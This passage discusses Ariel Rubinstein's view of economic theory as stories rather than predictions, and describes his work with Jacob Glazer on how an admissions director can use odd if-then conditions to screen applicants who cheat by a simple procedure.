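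Rubinstein's demand for an example was fair, especially since Simon had conceded that little of the psychological research was about economic behaviour. Artinger and Gigerenzer's work on used-car dealers is closer to what Rubinstein asked for, because it begins with the pricing rule that dealers follow.

He also restates his own position in the review, that economic theorists study arguments and that understanding which arguments people could make about a situation is very far from predicting which ones they will make.

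By the August 2026 revision of his survey, Rubinstein was describing economic theory as a collection of stories about human interaction, usually told in formal language. He still denied that it should make predictions. In 1998 he had left open the worry about arbitrariness, but he now answered that every model makes very special assumptions and that full rationality is one of them. His definition of a good model also included part of his old concession, since it required the model's procedure to have some relation to what people do in real life.

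One of his examples, from work with Jacob Glazer, shows how much evidence he has in mind. A director wants to admit only applicants whose preferences are consistent, meaning that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Applicants report their preference for each pair and know the conditions for admission. Each condition has the form "if you prefer this, then you must prefer that". An applicant whose true answers break a condition tries reversing the answer in its "then" part, and gives up if that fails.

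The director can exploit this habit by adding odd conditions, such as "if you prefer a to both b and c, then you must prefer c to b". An applicant who truly ranks a above b above c breaks this condition, reverses one answer and gets in. An applicant who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a breaks the basic consistency condition. Reversing the answer about a and c produces the ranking a, b, c, which breaks the odd condition, so the applicant fails. Perfectly rational applicants would all find an acceptable set of answers.

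Rubinstein says that nobody claims most people follow this exact procedure. But he and Glazer ran experiments that supported its two main assumptions, that people who cheat start from the truth and that they fix a violated if-then condition by changing the "then" part. He cites no comparable evidence for the machine game, which he presents in the same survey.
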